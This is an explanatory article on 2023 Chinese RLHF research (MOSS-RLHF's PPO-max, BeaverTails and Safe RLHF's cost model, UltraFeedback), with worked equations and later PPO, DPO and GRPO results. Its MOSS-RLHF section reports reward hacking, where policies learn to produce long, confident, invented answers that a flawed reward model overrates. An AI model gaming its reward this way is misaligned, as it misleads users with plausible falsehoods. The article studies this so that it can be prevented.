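# Chinese RLHF research in 2023: MOSS-RLHF, Safe RLHF and UltraFeedback

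## RLHF in 2023 and the three Chinese projects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. A raw language model only continues a text with likely next words, and RLHF did much to turn such models into assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed most of the method between 2017 and 2022. They published papers about it, but outsiders lacked many of the parts needed to repeat the work.

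In 2023, three university groups in China openly released some of the parts needed for RLHF. Fudan University in Shanghai studied the training algorithm and released MOSS-RLHF. Peking University built a dataset, BeaverTails, and a training method, Safe RLHF, both of which treat helpfulness and harm separately. Tsinghua University and the open-source community OpenBMB made UltraFeedback, a large collection of model answers scored by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

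### The three stages

All three groups started from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe starts with a pretrained model (GPT-3 for InstructGPT) and applies supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning in turn.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting SFT model already behaves roughly like an assistant. But imitation reaches its limits fairly soon, because good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one,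 as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Reward modelling makes use of that. Labellers look at several answers to one prompt and say which they prefer; two answers with such a label form a preference pair. At OpenAI each labeller ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices:

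$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 7.39/10.11$, or 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of their probability. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second.

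*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. In both systems, only the difference matters. Scores of 102 and 101 also give a 73% chance that the first answer is preferred, so a score on its own does not show whether an answer is good or safe. Peking's cost model, a second model that scores harm, needed extra labels to make zero meaningful. Preference labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group with 69.6% accuracy.

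Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The SFT model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This stage needs no new human labels. It does carry a risk, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to what it trained on, and the policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. The usual safeguard is a deduction from the reward, the KL penalty, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write as:

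$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability of the answer under the policy divided by its probability under the SFT model. If the policy has become ten times as likely to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing into one style of answer and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

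The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which shifts the policy towards better-scoring answers while limiting how far each update can move it. The usual setup also has a KL penalty for distance from the SFT model, because PPO only limits how far the policy moves from its previous version.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced in May of that year, trains on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. For a given reward and KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form: the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Solving that for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted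 from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the paper's experiments, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. It was still unclear how DPO would compare with an explicit reward model on unfamiliar prompts.

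### What was public by mid-2023

The ideas behind RLHF had already been published. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by comparing video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

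Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training alone. Some of that advantage came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. The team released 64,832 comparisons and the code for running its smaller models. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to general instructions. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

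Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something dangerous, and left the harder design decisions to later work. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues took up the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For one dataset, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the better answer. For a second, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the worse answer. A reward model trained mainly for one of these qualities did much worse than chance on the other, which is strong evidence that the two aims conflict. Training on a mixture of both datasets worked far better. Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and the harmlessness comparisons afterwards. Its next step, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human labels for helpfulness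 but replaced human labels for harm with AI feedback, meaning judgements by a language model guided by a short list of written principles.

Readers of these papers still could not easily run the method. Open libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL could already run PPO on language models, so Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) put it a little too strongly when they complain of an "absence of open-source implementations" in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, the Fudan report. But PPO was hard to run successfully, because it has to coordinate four models at once (the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward), and small changes in its settings can ruin the result. Each failed run uses a good deal of computing time. Zheng and colleagues write that this deterred researchers from attempting the reinforcement learning stage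 at all, and most open projects of the time relied on supervised fine-tuning. The same complaints led researchers to look for substitutes. Besides DPO, Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, lists RRHF and RAFT, whose developers wanted to avoid PPO's instability and heavy memory use.

Reward models and data were also scarce. *UltraFeedback*, the Tsinghua paper (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), notes that the leading companies seldom released either. Anthropic's helpfulness set, with about 118,000 comparisons, was the one large general-purpose collection available. By the paper's count, the volunteer project OpenAssistant offered about 18,000 comparisons, and OpenAI's WebGPT set, which covers only question answering with web search, had about 20,000.

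### The three groups and their releases

The Fudan NLP Group published its report in July 2023, with three co-authors from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MOSS-RLHF is named after MOSS, a chatbot that Fudan had opened to the public earlier that year. The group tested PPO's many small implementation choices and combined the ones that kept training stable into a version called PPO-max. The work required English and Chinese reward models. The English one started from LLaMA-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had made available to researchers, and was trained on 160,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The Chinese one started from OpenChineseLLaMA, a LLaMA-7B further pretrained on Chinese text, and the group hired professional annotators to label 39,000 pairs for it. The group released both reward models and the complete PPO-max code.

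Peking University's two papers have no outside partners. For *BeaverTails*, also from July, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts that Anthropic's testers had written to provoke harmful replies and generated answers with Alpaca-7B, Stanford's instruction-following version of LLaMA. More than 70 crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe and ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger of the two released versions has 361,903 comparisons for each ranking and 333,963 safety annotations. The annotations cover 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, because several people judged most pairs. For *Safe RLHF*, from October, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same labelling scheme to train Alpaca-7B over three rounds, and released the data and training code from every round.

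UltraFeedback also appeared in October 2023. Tsinghua worked on the first version with the start-up ModelBest, the insurance group Ping An's technology arm and East China Normal University; a later version adds Tencent. The team collected 63,967 instructions, gathered four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 rate and criticise every answer. This produced about 340,000 comparisons without any human labelling. The team released the data along with a reward model (UltraRM), a model that writes critiques (UltraCM) and a chat model trained with PPO.

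| Project | Part of the pipeline | Starting model | Source of labels | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-RLHF (Fudan, ByteDance) | Reinforcement learning with PPO | LLaMA-7B; OpenChineseLLaMA | Anthropic's English pairs; hired annotators for Chinese | Two reward models, PPO-max code |
| BeaverTails and Safe RLHF (Peking) | Preference labels and training objective, with harm separate from helpfulness | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers | Safety labels, two sets of comparisons, training code |
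| UltraFeedback (Tsinghua, ModelBest and others) | Preference data | LLaMA2-13B for the reward and critique models | GPT-4 | Ratings and critiques, reward, critique and chat models |

Every starting model in the table descends from Meta's LLaMA family. All three projects also used Anthropic's data. Its pairs trained Fudan's English reward model, its provocative prompts became the questions in BeaverTails, and its helpfulness comparisons helped train the final UltraRM, alongside datasets from OpenAI and Stanford. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and the Fudan and Peking groups used GPT-4 alongside human judges to compare their finished models. The preference data was mostly English. Peking's crowdworkers had to be proficient in English, and Fudan's 39,000 pairs are the only substantial set of Chinese preferences that any of the three groups collected for its experiments.

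Building on other people's models also created a technical problem. OpenAI had found that RLHF could weaken a model's general language abilities, and that mixing some of the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage largely prevented this. Meta had shared LLaMA's weights but not its pretraining data, so Dai and colleagues had to use Stanford's 52,000 Alpaca instructions instead.

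## Keeping reinforcement learning stable: MOSS-RLHF

The Fudan group wanted to know why PPO often fails when training language models, and which of its many settings prevent this.

### One step of PPO

From here on, "reference model" means PPO's frozen copy of the SFT model, and "critic" means the value model. The critic takes an unfinished answer and estimates how much reward the policy will end up with.

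A step begins with the policy answering a batch of prompts, 128 of them in Fudan's experiments. Each answer gets a single score, but the policy writes it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and some tokens contribute more to the score than others. PPO therefore uses the critic to work out an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went from that token on than the critic had expected. The usual method is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

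$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero until the last token, ignoring the KL penalty. $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate before that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, usually set to 1 in language model training. If a three-token answer scores 1 and the critic's estimates before the three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the values of $\delta$ are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is 0.3, which is only as accurate as the critic's estimates. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.8, the actual score minus the first estimate, which avoids the critic's later errors but includes all the randomness in the rest of the answer. Fudan used $\lambda = 0.9$, which gives 0.70.

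The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, within limits. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token has an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, its unclipped term is 3. The clip cuts the ratio to 1.2, which lowers the term to 2.4, and making the token still more probable does not raise the objective. If the advantage is −2 instead, the unclipped and clipped terms are −3 and −2.4, and the objective uses the minimum, −3. So when the policy has made a bad token more likely, the clip does not weaken the update that makes it less likely again. The critic is trained to reduce the squared gap between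 its estimates and the rewards that the answers received.

### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues first ran plain PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese SFT model. The reward rose and the training loss settled, as they would in a successful run, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers any better. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly and was using them everywhere, a failure the paper calls pattern collapse.

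The reward model's mistakes suggest how this happens. In one test pair about the Chinese gymnast Zou Kai, Fudan's reward model scored a longer answer with invented facts much higher than a short, correct one. In an English pair, it scored a confident but inaccurate description of an Iraqi dish above a reply asking the user for more details. Training against such a model encourages long, confident answers whether or not they are true.

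Three other measurements did reveal the collapse. Answers became longer, and the KL divergence from the SFT model grew. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, fell because the policy was confidently repeating familiar patterns. The group recommends watching these measurements during training instead of reward and loss. They can only help detect collapse, and the group found no measurement that could predict which of two stable runs would produce the better model.

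### The settings that mattered

The group then tested possible remedies using the same measurements, including some that change the scores. Dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, which had helped in other kinds of reinforcement learning, made no visible difference. Normalising rewards (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and then cutting off extreme values helped, but even with a tight cutoff of 0.3 standard deviations, the warning measurements kept rising slowly, so a longer run would probably have collapsed too. Treating advantages the same way had a similar effect and was harder to tune. Some of these fixes also interfered with each other when combined, and the group advises applying them to the reward alone.

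Limits on how far the policy could move worked better. A KL penalty on every token, with a weight of 0.05, kept training stable over long runs. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect, and the fifty-fold difference may explain much of the disagreement. Higher weights kept the policy closer to the SFT model but lowered the reward it reached. PPO's own clip could not replace the penalty. Changing the clip's threshold, $\epsilon$, made little difference, which makes sense because the clip limits each update, and many small updates can still add up to a large drift. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping several next tokens probable, could also stabilise training, but changing one of its thresholds by 10% made the run fail.

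PPO badly damaged the language ability of a pretrained model that had not first gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The choice of starting model mattered less for the critic, and initializing it from the reward model or the SFT model led to similar results. Training the critic alone before updating the policy made the early steps smoother.

PPO-max combines the best choices:

- It normalises and clips rewards, using a running record of their mean and variance, and subtracts a KL penalty for each token.
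- It starts the critic from the reward model and trains it before PPO begins.
- It caps the size of each parameter update, clips the critic's loss and reuses only a small stock of recent answers.
- It mixes in ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT did.

With these settings, the Fudan group trained for 10,000 steps without a collapse. All the parts already existed, and the group's contribution was to identify which ones are necessary for language models and to publish the training curves, including those of failed runs.

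### How good the models were

Human judges compared the PPO-max models with the SFT models they started from, using prompts held out of training. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, the judges preferred the PPO-max answer 62% of the time and the SFT answer 5% of the time; the rest were ties. The gain was much smaller on ordinary requests, where the judges preferred PPO-max 44% to 30%. The Chinese model also improved on both kinds of prompt.

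With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO-max reduced the English model's losses to ChatGPT from 45% of prompts to 24%, and the Chinese model's from 37% to 29%. This is clear progress, but it does not support the claim of "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT" in the paper's introduction. In the results section, Zheng and colleagues write that their models "still lag behind". The comparison covers only harmlessness, so it gives no evidence about helpfulness, where a 7-billion-parameter model was probably further behind.

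The Chinese model also lost some knowledge during training. Its score on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, fell after PPO, and mixing in pretraining text reversed part of the drop. The paper lists this mixing as part of PPO-max but tests it here as a separate variant, so it is unclear which version produced the other results.

The evidence for the recipe is fairly narrow. The group worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models and compared the settings mostly on a subset of its Chinese data, often stopping training before a model had reached its best. It also studied stability more than final quality, and acknowledged that stable training does not guarantee a good model. The group released the SFT model, the reward model and the final policy for English, so outsiders could rerun that training. It did not release the Chinese SFT model, which was the starting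 point for most of the comparisons.

The group presented the work at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on instruction tuning under the title *Delve into PPO*. The paper won the workshop's best paper award, according to the group's project page, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023).

### Part II: finding the wrong labels

The first report ended with the question of what to do without a good reward model. The group took this up in January 2024 in a second report, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic preference pairs, shuffled into a different order for each model. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result over the ten models. They call this average the preference strength. A large positive value means that the models, on average, scored the human-preferred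 answer much higher than the other, and a negative value means that they scored it lower, even though they were trained on that pair.

About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength. To check whether their labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the highest-strength group, 54.4% where the strength was near zero, and only 16.4% in the lowest-strength group. In one pair with a strength of 0.0027, both replies to a request for a running routine asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted, so a labeller had little to choose between.

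Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by strength. The models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two performed at about chance level. The models learned mostly from the remaining pairs. The strongest tenth alone did not produce the best model, because its pairs were so easy that the model learned superficial patterns.

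The group proposed three remedies. The first flips the labels of pairs with negative strength. The second softens labels, so that the model is trained toward, say, 90% confidence in the chosen answer instead of 100%. The third requires a larger score gap where the preference is stronger. The weakness of voting is that ten models trained on the same data can share a bias, such as favoring long answers. Voting therefore identifies labels that clash with the general pattern, and some of those may be correct.

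The cleaned data changed one of the first report's main conclusions. The group ran PPO with no KL penalty. The policy's divergence from the SFT model rose sharply late in training and fluctuated with ordinary reward models, but it grew steadily and training remained stable with reward models trained on flipped or softened labels. The KL penalty had apparently been compensating, at least in part, for an unreliable reward model. GPT-4 also judged the resulting models clearly better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on helpful ones.

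Cleaning the data does not help once the policy's answers have become unlike those in the reward model's training data. The group developed MetaRM to address this problem without new human labels. It retrains the reward model on the old preference pairs while also training it to give clearly different scores to different answers from the new policy. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model on 44% of helpfulness prompts after one round and 69% after three, but only 65% after four, so the gains from reusing old labels appear to be limited.

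### PPO, DPO and methods without a critic

By early 2024 many researchers had moved to DPO, which has no reward model or critic to stabilise. Methods like DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, but products such as ChatGPT and Claude relied on a reward model and PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) investigated this discrepancy in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, and found that well-tuned PPO was better. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. PPO also won on Peking's safety data. The gap was widest in competitive programming, where PPO solved 22.4% of the problems in the CodeContests benchmark and DPO solved none.

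This supports Fudan's view that PPO's poor reputation came largely from poor settings, but the two teams' advice differs in detail. Xu and colleagues found that normalising advantages, using large batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy made the most difference. Fudan preferred to adjust rewards and kept the reference model fixed.

Another line of work simplified PPO by comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (March 2024), Shen, Zhang and colleagues from Fudan and ByteDance had the SFT model answer every training prompt several times, then subtracted the average score of those answers from the policy's reward. A mediocre answer to an easy prompt therefore no longer earns a high reward. On harmlessness, human judges preferred this method to plain PPO in 32.4%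 of cases, preferred plain PPO in 14.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes further and removes the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Every token in a correct answer then gets 0.75 before scaling, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. This avoids the memory and trouble of training a critic, but it gives every step in an answer equal credit, whether or not the step is useful.

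GRPO became popular for training models to reason, where a program usually checks the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem, so no preference-based reward model is involved. Liu and colleagues report that PPO was still among the most widely used methods for RLHF in 2026.

### Fudan's advice in reasoning training

Two of Fudan's recommendations met new conditions in training for reasoning, where answers are far longer and rewards more reliable. At ByteDance, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that standard PPO made long reasoning collapse into short answers. They traced part of the problem to the common practice of starting the critic from the reward model, for which they cite Fudan's first report. A reward model learns to score complete answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its estimates therefore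 rise merely because the text is nearing its end. Each small rise counts as a positive $\delta$, and these add up most for the earliest tokens. Training then favours early tokens over later ones, and the answers get shorter.

Yuan and colleagues' main fix was to train the critic first, on answers from a fixed policy. The Fudan team had also recommended this and had pointed out the mismatch between scoring a whole answer and judging each token, but in its chat experiments the critic's starting point made little difference. Yuan and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic and kept it at 0.95 for the policy. With 0.95 for both, a token 100 places before the end receives only about 0.6% of the final reward signal ($0.95^{100}$), and reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

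On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 5.6% with plain PPO, 29.4% with the pre-trained critic and 41.9% with both changes. GRPO scored 35.8% on the same test. *VAPO* (2025) kept both changes.

The KL penalty has had a more mixed history. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero, arguing that a policy cannot exploit a rule-based answer check the way it exploits a learned reward model. That fits the finding in Fudan's second report that better reward models make the penalty less necessary. But removing the penalty can still harm a model even when the reward is correct. In *APO* (2025), an experiment on models that reason about images, training without the penalty was faster at first. Later the model began to forget earlier knowledge and did worse on general benchmarks than the model trained with the penalty.

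*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for long training runs and argues that the case for dropping it applies mostly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. It periodically resets the reference model because a fixed one eventually limits progress. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also resets the reference periodically, to keep a model trained to be brief from losing its ability to reason. The penalty therefore still seems useful in long runs, but with a reference that is updated as the policy changes, unlike the frozen one in PPO-max.

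Many leading models of 2026, including those from DeepSeek, Kimi and Xiaomi, are still trained without a critic. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, make a good case for bringing it back. They pre-train the critic on answers from policies of different strengths, because a weak starting policy produces few long answers that are correct. On a 397-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 87.3 on five reasoning benchmarks, against 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. Each training step took 27–40% longer, and the team did not systematically check how much results vary between runs.

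The critic-based method had a larger lead when the policy wrote only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group of answers to average over. On a 35-billion-parameter model, it reached 80.9 here, while the better of two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and then declined. Several of the MOSS-RLHF authors are working on the same problem. Their 2026 method, EVPO, adjusts how much training relies on the critic according to how well the critic predicts the reward.

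## Separate scores for helpfulness and harm: BeaverTails and Safe RLHF

Fudan's reward models gave every answer a single score. The Peking group thought one score was inadequate for dangerous requests. If a user asks how to commit a crime, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. A labeller asked to pick the better answer must decide how much each quality counts, and labellers will decide differently. A reward model trained on their choices learns a mixture of these decisions, which developers cannot easily adjust afterwards. The Peking group therefore collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm, trained a model on each kind, and combined the models' scores only during reinforcement learning.

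### How the crowdworkers labelled BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers judge each question together with its answer, in two stages. Workers first checked the pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and misinformation. They labeled a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A dangerous question could still form a safe pair if the answer removed the risk, for example by refusing and explaining the law. A filter applied only to questions could not distinguish such a pair from one with a harmful answer.

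In the second stage, workers ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged helpfulness regardless of harm, and in the harmlessness ranking they had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

The larger release draws on 16,851 prompts, and about 55% of its safety labels are "unsafe". Workers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, but on only 62.39% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of the harmlessness comparisons. Judging whether an answer is harmful is apparently much easier than judging which of two answers is more harmful. The harm categories overlap, and some, such as child abuse and animal abuse, have few examples.

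### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Safe RLHF trains an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model's score $C$ rises with harm. As with any Bradley-Terry model, the rankings alone don't determine the score at which an answer becomes unsafe.

The safety labels supply that point. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer $y_0$ exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. Labelling an answer unsafe then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(C(x,y) - 0) = \sigma(C(x,y))$. Labelling it safe is the opposite ranking, with probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. If $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, both cases become $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because only its cost enters the formula. The loss for a pair in which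 $y_1$ is the more harmful answer is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose $y_1$ is unsafe with a cost of 2, and $y_2$ is safe with a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but it raises the safe answer's cost to 4 and its term to 4.02. Training therefore pushes the costs of safe answers below zero and those of unsafe answers above it.

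In the first round, the cost model gave 95.62% of test answers a score with the correct sign. Accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, after the researchers added prompts designed to find the model's remaining weaknesses.

### Adjusting the weight on harm

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as the highest possible average reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

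$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \leq 0$$

The constant $d$ sets a safety margin. With $d = 3$, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. The Lagrangian method turns this limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \geq 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big]$$

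Training alternates between the two variables. PPO updates the policy using a separate advantage for reward and for cost, and combines them in the proportion 1 to $\lambda$. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The third round used $d = 3$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting multiplier of 1. If the average cost is −1, the limit is broken by 2, the logarithm rises by 0.08 and the multiplier becomes about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, the logarithm falls by 0.08 and the multiplier becomes about 0.92.

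The multiplier also appears on the right-hand side, so it rises faster than it falls. Ten updates at an average cost of −1 would raise it to about 4, giving harm 80% of the weight in the policy update. Ten updates at −5 would lower it only to about 0.55.

Training still uses a KL penalty, with half subtracted from the reward and half added to the cost. This split keeps the penalty's overall weight constant as $\lambda$ changes. Each round uses the previous round's policy as the reference model.

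### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The group applied the whole procedure to Alpaca-7B three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. The first round relied mainly on public safety prompts. Before each later round, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts of the kinds that had succeeded. Crowdworkers labelled three to six new answers per prompt, and the group trained new reward and cost models.

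Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the final model. In Elo ratings fitted to pairwise comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness by 364 points with human judges and 245 with GPT-4. On harmlessness, it led by 238 points with human judges and 268 with GPT-4. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 about 80%. These gains are large, but Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve, and most of the evaluation prompts came from sources designed to test safety.

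Dai and colleagues then checked whether the adjustable multiplier was necessary. They trained models on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4 rated these models below the Safe RLHF model.

Other experiments replaced parts of the method. The following table shows win rates against Alpaca-7B in the tests by Ji and colleagues, as judged by GPT-4.

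| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Cost from 14 harm classifiers, highest probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Cost from 14 harm classifiers, average probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO with a single label for overall quality | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO on Anthropic's preference data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The classifiers estimate whether an answer falls into each category of harm, but they are not trained on the rankings of which answers are worse. Averaging their outputs works especially badly because an answer in several categories is not necessarily more dangerous than one in a single serious category. Dai and colleagues also found that a classifier alone reduced harm much less than their cost model.

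The single-label model was trained with different labels and without the Lagrangian method, so the comparison cannot show how much of its worse performance came from the labels.

### Do separate labels reduce disagreement?

The Peking group also argues that separate questions make the labellers' task clearer. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. When the researchers checked samples of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall-preference labels.

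In BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the separate rankings 62.39% and 60.91% of the time, about as often as they agreed on the single labels in Safe RLHF. The two datasets contain different answers, so this does not refute the claim that separate rankings improve agreement, but it suggests that the difficulty of the comparisons matters at least as much as how the question is asked. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers, who gave a single ranking, agreed more often than Peking's in either dataset, though on more ordinary prompts. In early consultations, the Peking researchers also found that crowdworkers could struggle to keep helpfulness and harmlessness apart, so they wrote detailed guides to help them.

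The stronger argument for separate labels is that developers can later change the balance between helpfulness and harm without collecting new preferences, for example by tightening the safety limit and retraining the policy.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023, also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The two methods differ mainly in how they combine the scores. Dai and colleagues point out that Meta's developers must set the balance by hand, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts it during training to meet a chosen limit. Their experiments with fixed weights are the closest test of this difference, but those experiments did not reproduce Meta's system.

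Safe RLHF still needs some manual tuning. Between the first and second rounds, the group lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3, quadrupled the multiplier's learning rate and halved its starting value. But a cost limit is easier to interpret than a weight, because zero marks the border of safety, while the effect of a weight of 2 depends on the scales of the reward and cost models.

### The problem with an average

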